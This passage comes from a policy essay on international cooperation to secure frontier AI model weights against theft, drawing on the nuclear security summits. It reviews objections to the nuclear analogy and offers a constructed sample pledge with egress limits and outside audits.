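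The plan has made little public progress. The leaders signed nothing on AI in Beijing, and Trump described the subject of their talks as "standard guardrails", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. In September they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither comes with verification or enforcement. The closest wording to the May plan in the official statements Lonergan quotes is a Chinese line about jointly preventing "the misuse and abuse of AI". By November the dialogue was also meant to cover methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

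A pledge limited to nonstate thieves might survive between such rivals. It doesn't require either government to admit that it spies, and each can carry it out at home by requiring its own companies to reach something like SL3 and by prosecuting thieves. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a similar point about the incident channel, telling Lim and Kok that it needs shared vulnerabilities more than mutual trust. Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, though nobody has tested that promise yet.

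But these mechanisms would soon reach their limits, because some participating governments might want to steal weights themselves. Defences that stop criminals also hinder spies, so such a government would have a reason to keep the common standard at SL3 and no higher. States can also work through criminals. If hackers with no official ties stole a model from an American company and it turned up in China, the US government would probably not believe that the Chinese government knew nothing. A government that discovered a theft would also hesitate to report it through the incident channel if the government receiving the report might be responsible.

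Open-weight models create another difficulty, because several of the best come from China and anyone can download them, including the criminals the protocol was supposed to stop. China could reasonably ask why it should help guard American weights from nonstate actors while Washington complains about Chinese companies that publish theirs. The pledge would have to cover only unreleased weights, as the companies' own commitments do, or negotiations would turn into an argument about open-source AI.

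Such a pledge would probably last as a set of parallel promises that each government keeps on its own territory, but it would probably fail as soon as it required one side to inspect the other's defences. Rivals can inspect some things. Wasil and colleagues note that under the first START treaty on nuclear weapons, inspectors stayed at certain sites around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry an item that the treaty limited. But those inspectors were there to count weapons, whereas an inspector who examines how a company protects its weights learns how to get past those protections.

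The White House left Iran, North Korea and Syria out of the nuclear summits, and the United States could likewise build a stricter arrangement with only its allies. These countries could review security at one another's companies with less fear of spying, though allies spy on each other too. The arrangement wouldn't need China's consent to make American and European weights harder to steal. But it wouldn't protect Chinese weights, and criminals who stole an unreleased Chinese model could do as much harm with it as with an American or European one.

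### Objections to the comparison

Many researchers think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI in general. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on it and collected the usual objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is software and therefore hard to detect, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and people disagree about its dangers. Hatz also notes that releasing model weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

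Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even between very different things. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, and warnings from past failures. For example, the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. The comparison also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since serious people once proposed them for nuclear technology. Learning that a nuclear policy does not suit AI is useful too.

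The last point is true, but it makes the analogy too easy to defend, because no result could count against it. A more specific comparison, which could turn out to be wrong, is more useful. One work that Hatz reviewed, on American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, found that sharing the more complex technologies took a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. This suggests that peer review is the part of the summit method that will fail between rivals.

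*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes a more forceful attack. It argues that non-proliferation works like an export cartel, in which a few countries control something others can't get elsewhere, and that AI has no such ingredient. Computer chips come closest, but smugglers already move them, and other producers may catch up. The commentary also argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. It favors standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

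Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued the opposite about chips. Each of the nuclear-related goods under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield therefore thinks governments can borrow from nuclear institutions and concentrate on five to ten large companies. The argument assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power, and Belfield accepts that it would be much weaker if they didn't.

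Both sides are mostly arguing about how to stop others from building advanced AI. The nuclear summits had the narrower aim of getting owners to protect what they already had. A company can lock up its weights whether or not a competitor can train an equally good model, so the lack of a scarce ingredient is a weaker objection here. Belfield's figures still matter because they suggest the number of owners who need to make a pledge will stay small.

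The commentary's point about degrees does apply to weights, because a stolen model is soon out of date. A pledge on weights therefore has to take effect quickly and cover each new model as it appears. The commentary's preference for standards bodies also conflicts less with the summits than its title suggests. The 2014 joint statement was an attempt to make governments follow existing standards, and a pledge could similarly commit AI companies to RAND's security levels.

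### A sample pledge

The companies' 2023 promise to keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment" had no date, no measure and no checker. The following pledge has all three. It is a constructed example, and no company has made it:

> By 30 June 2027, we will keep the complete weights of each finished but unreleased frontier model at no more than three sites. Hardware will cap the combined rate at which data leaves these sites, so that copying one complete set of weights over the network would take at least 60 days. An outside auditor, approved by the US government, will count the sites and try to exceed the limit with a dummy file. By 31 July 2027, the auditor will publish whether we passed each test. This pledge takes effect if all six companies in the White House accord make it by 31 March 2027.

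For a one-terabyte model, the limit comes to about 1.5 megabits a second. It has to apply to the three sites together, because otherwise a thief could take a third of the file from each and finish in 20 days. The pledge covers only models that are finished but unreleased, because a popular product has to send out far more data than the limit allows, and so do data centres that train a model together. A thief could therefore still steal a model during training.

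The dummy file is there because written rules are a poor guide to how a defence performs, as the break-in at Y-12 showed. The auditor would see the sensitive details, but the public would learn only the number of sites and the test results. Government approval of the auditor should make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one, although the company would probably still pay for the audit.

The pledge would not stop an employee from leaving with a disk or with algorithmic secrets they remember. It also carries no penalty. A company that failed to meet it would be embarrassed on a known date, and the nuclear summits could do little more than that to a government.

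The final condition protects a careful company from having to go first, but it also gives each of the six companies a veto. The nuclear organisers avoided vetoes by inventing joint pledges. Limiting outgoing data costs fairly little while a model has no customers, so the companies could probably drop the condition for that measure and keep it for isolated networks and the other expensive parts of SL5.
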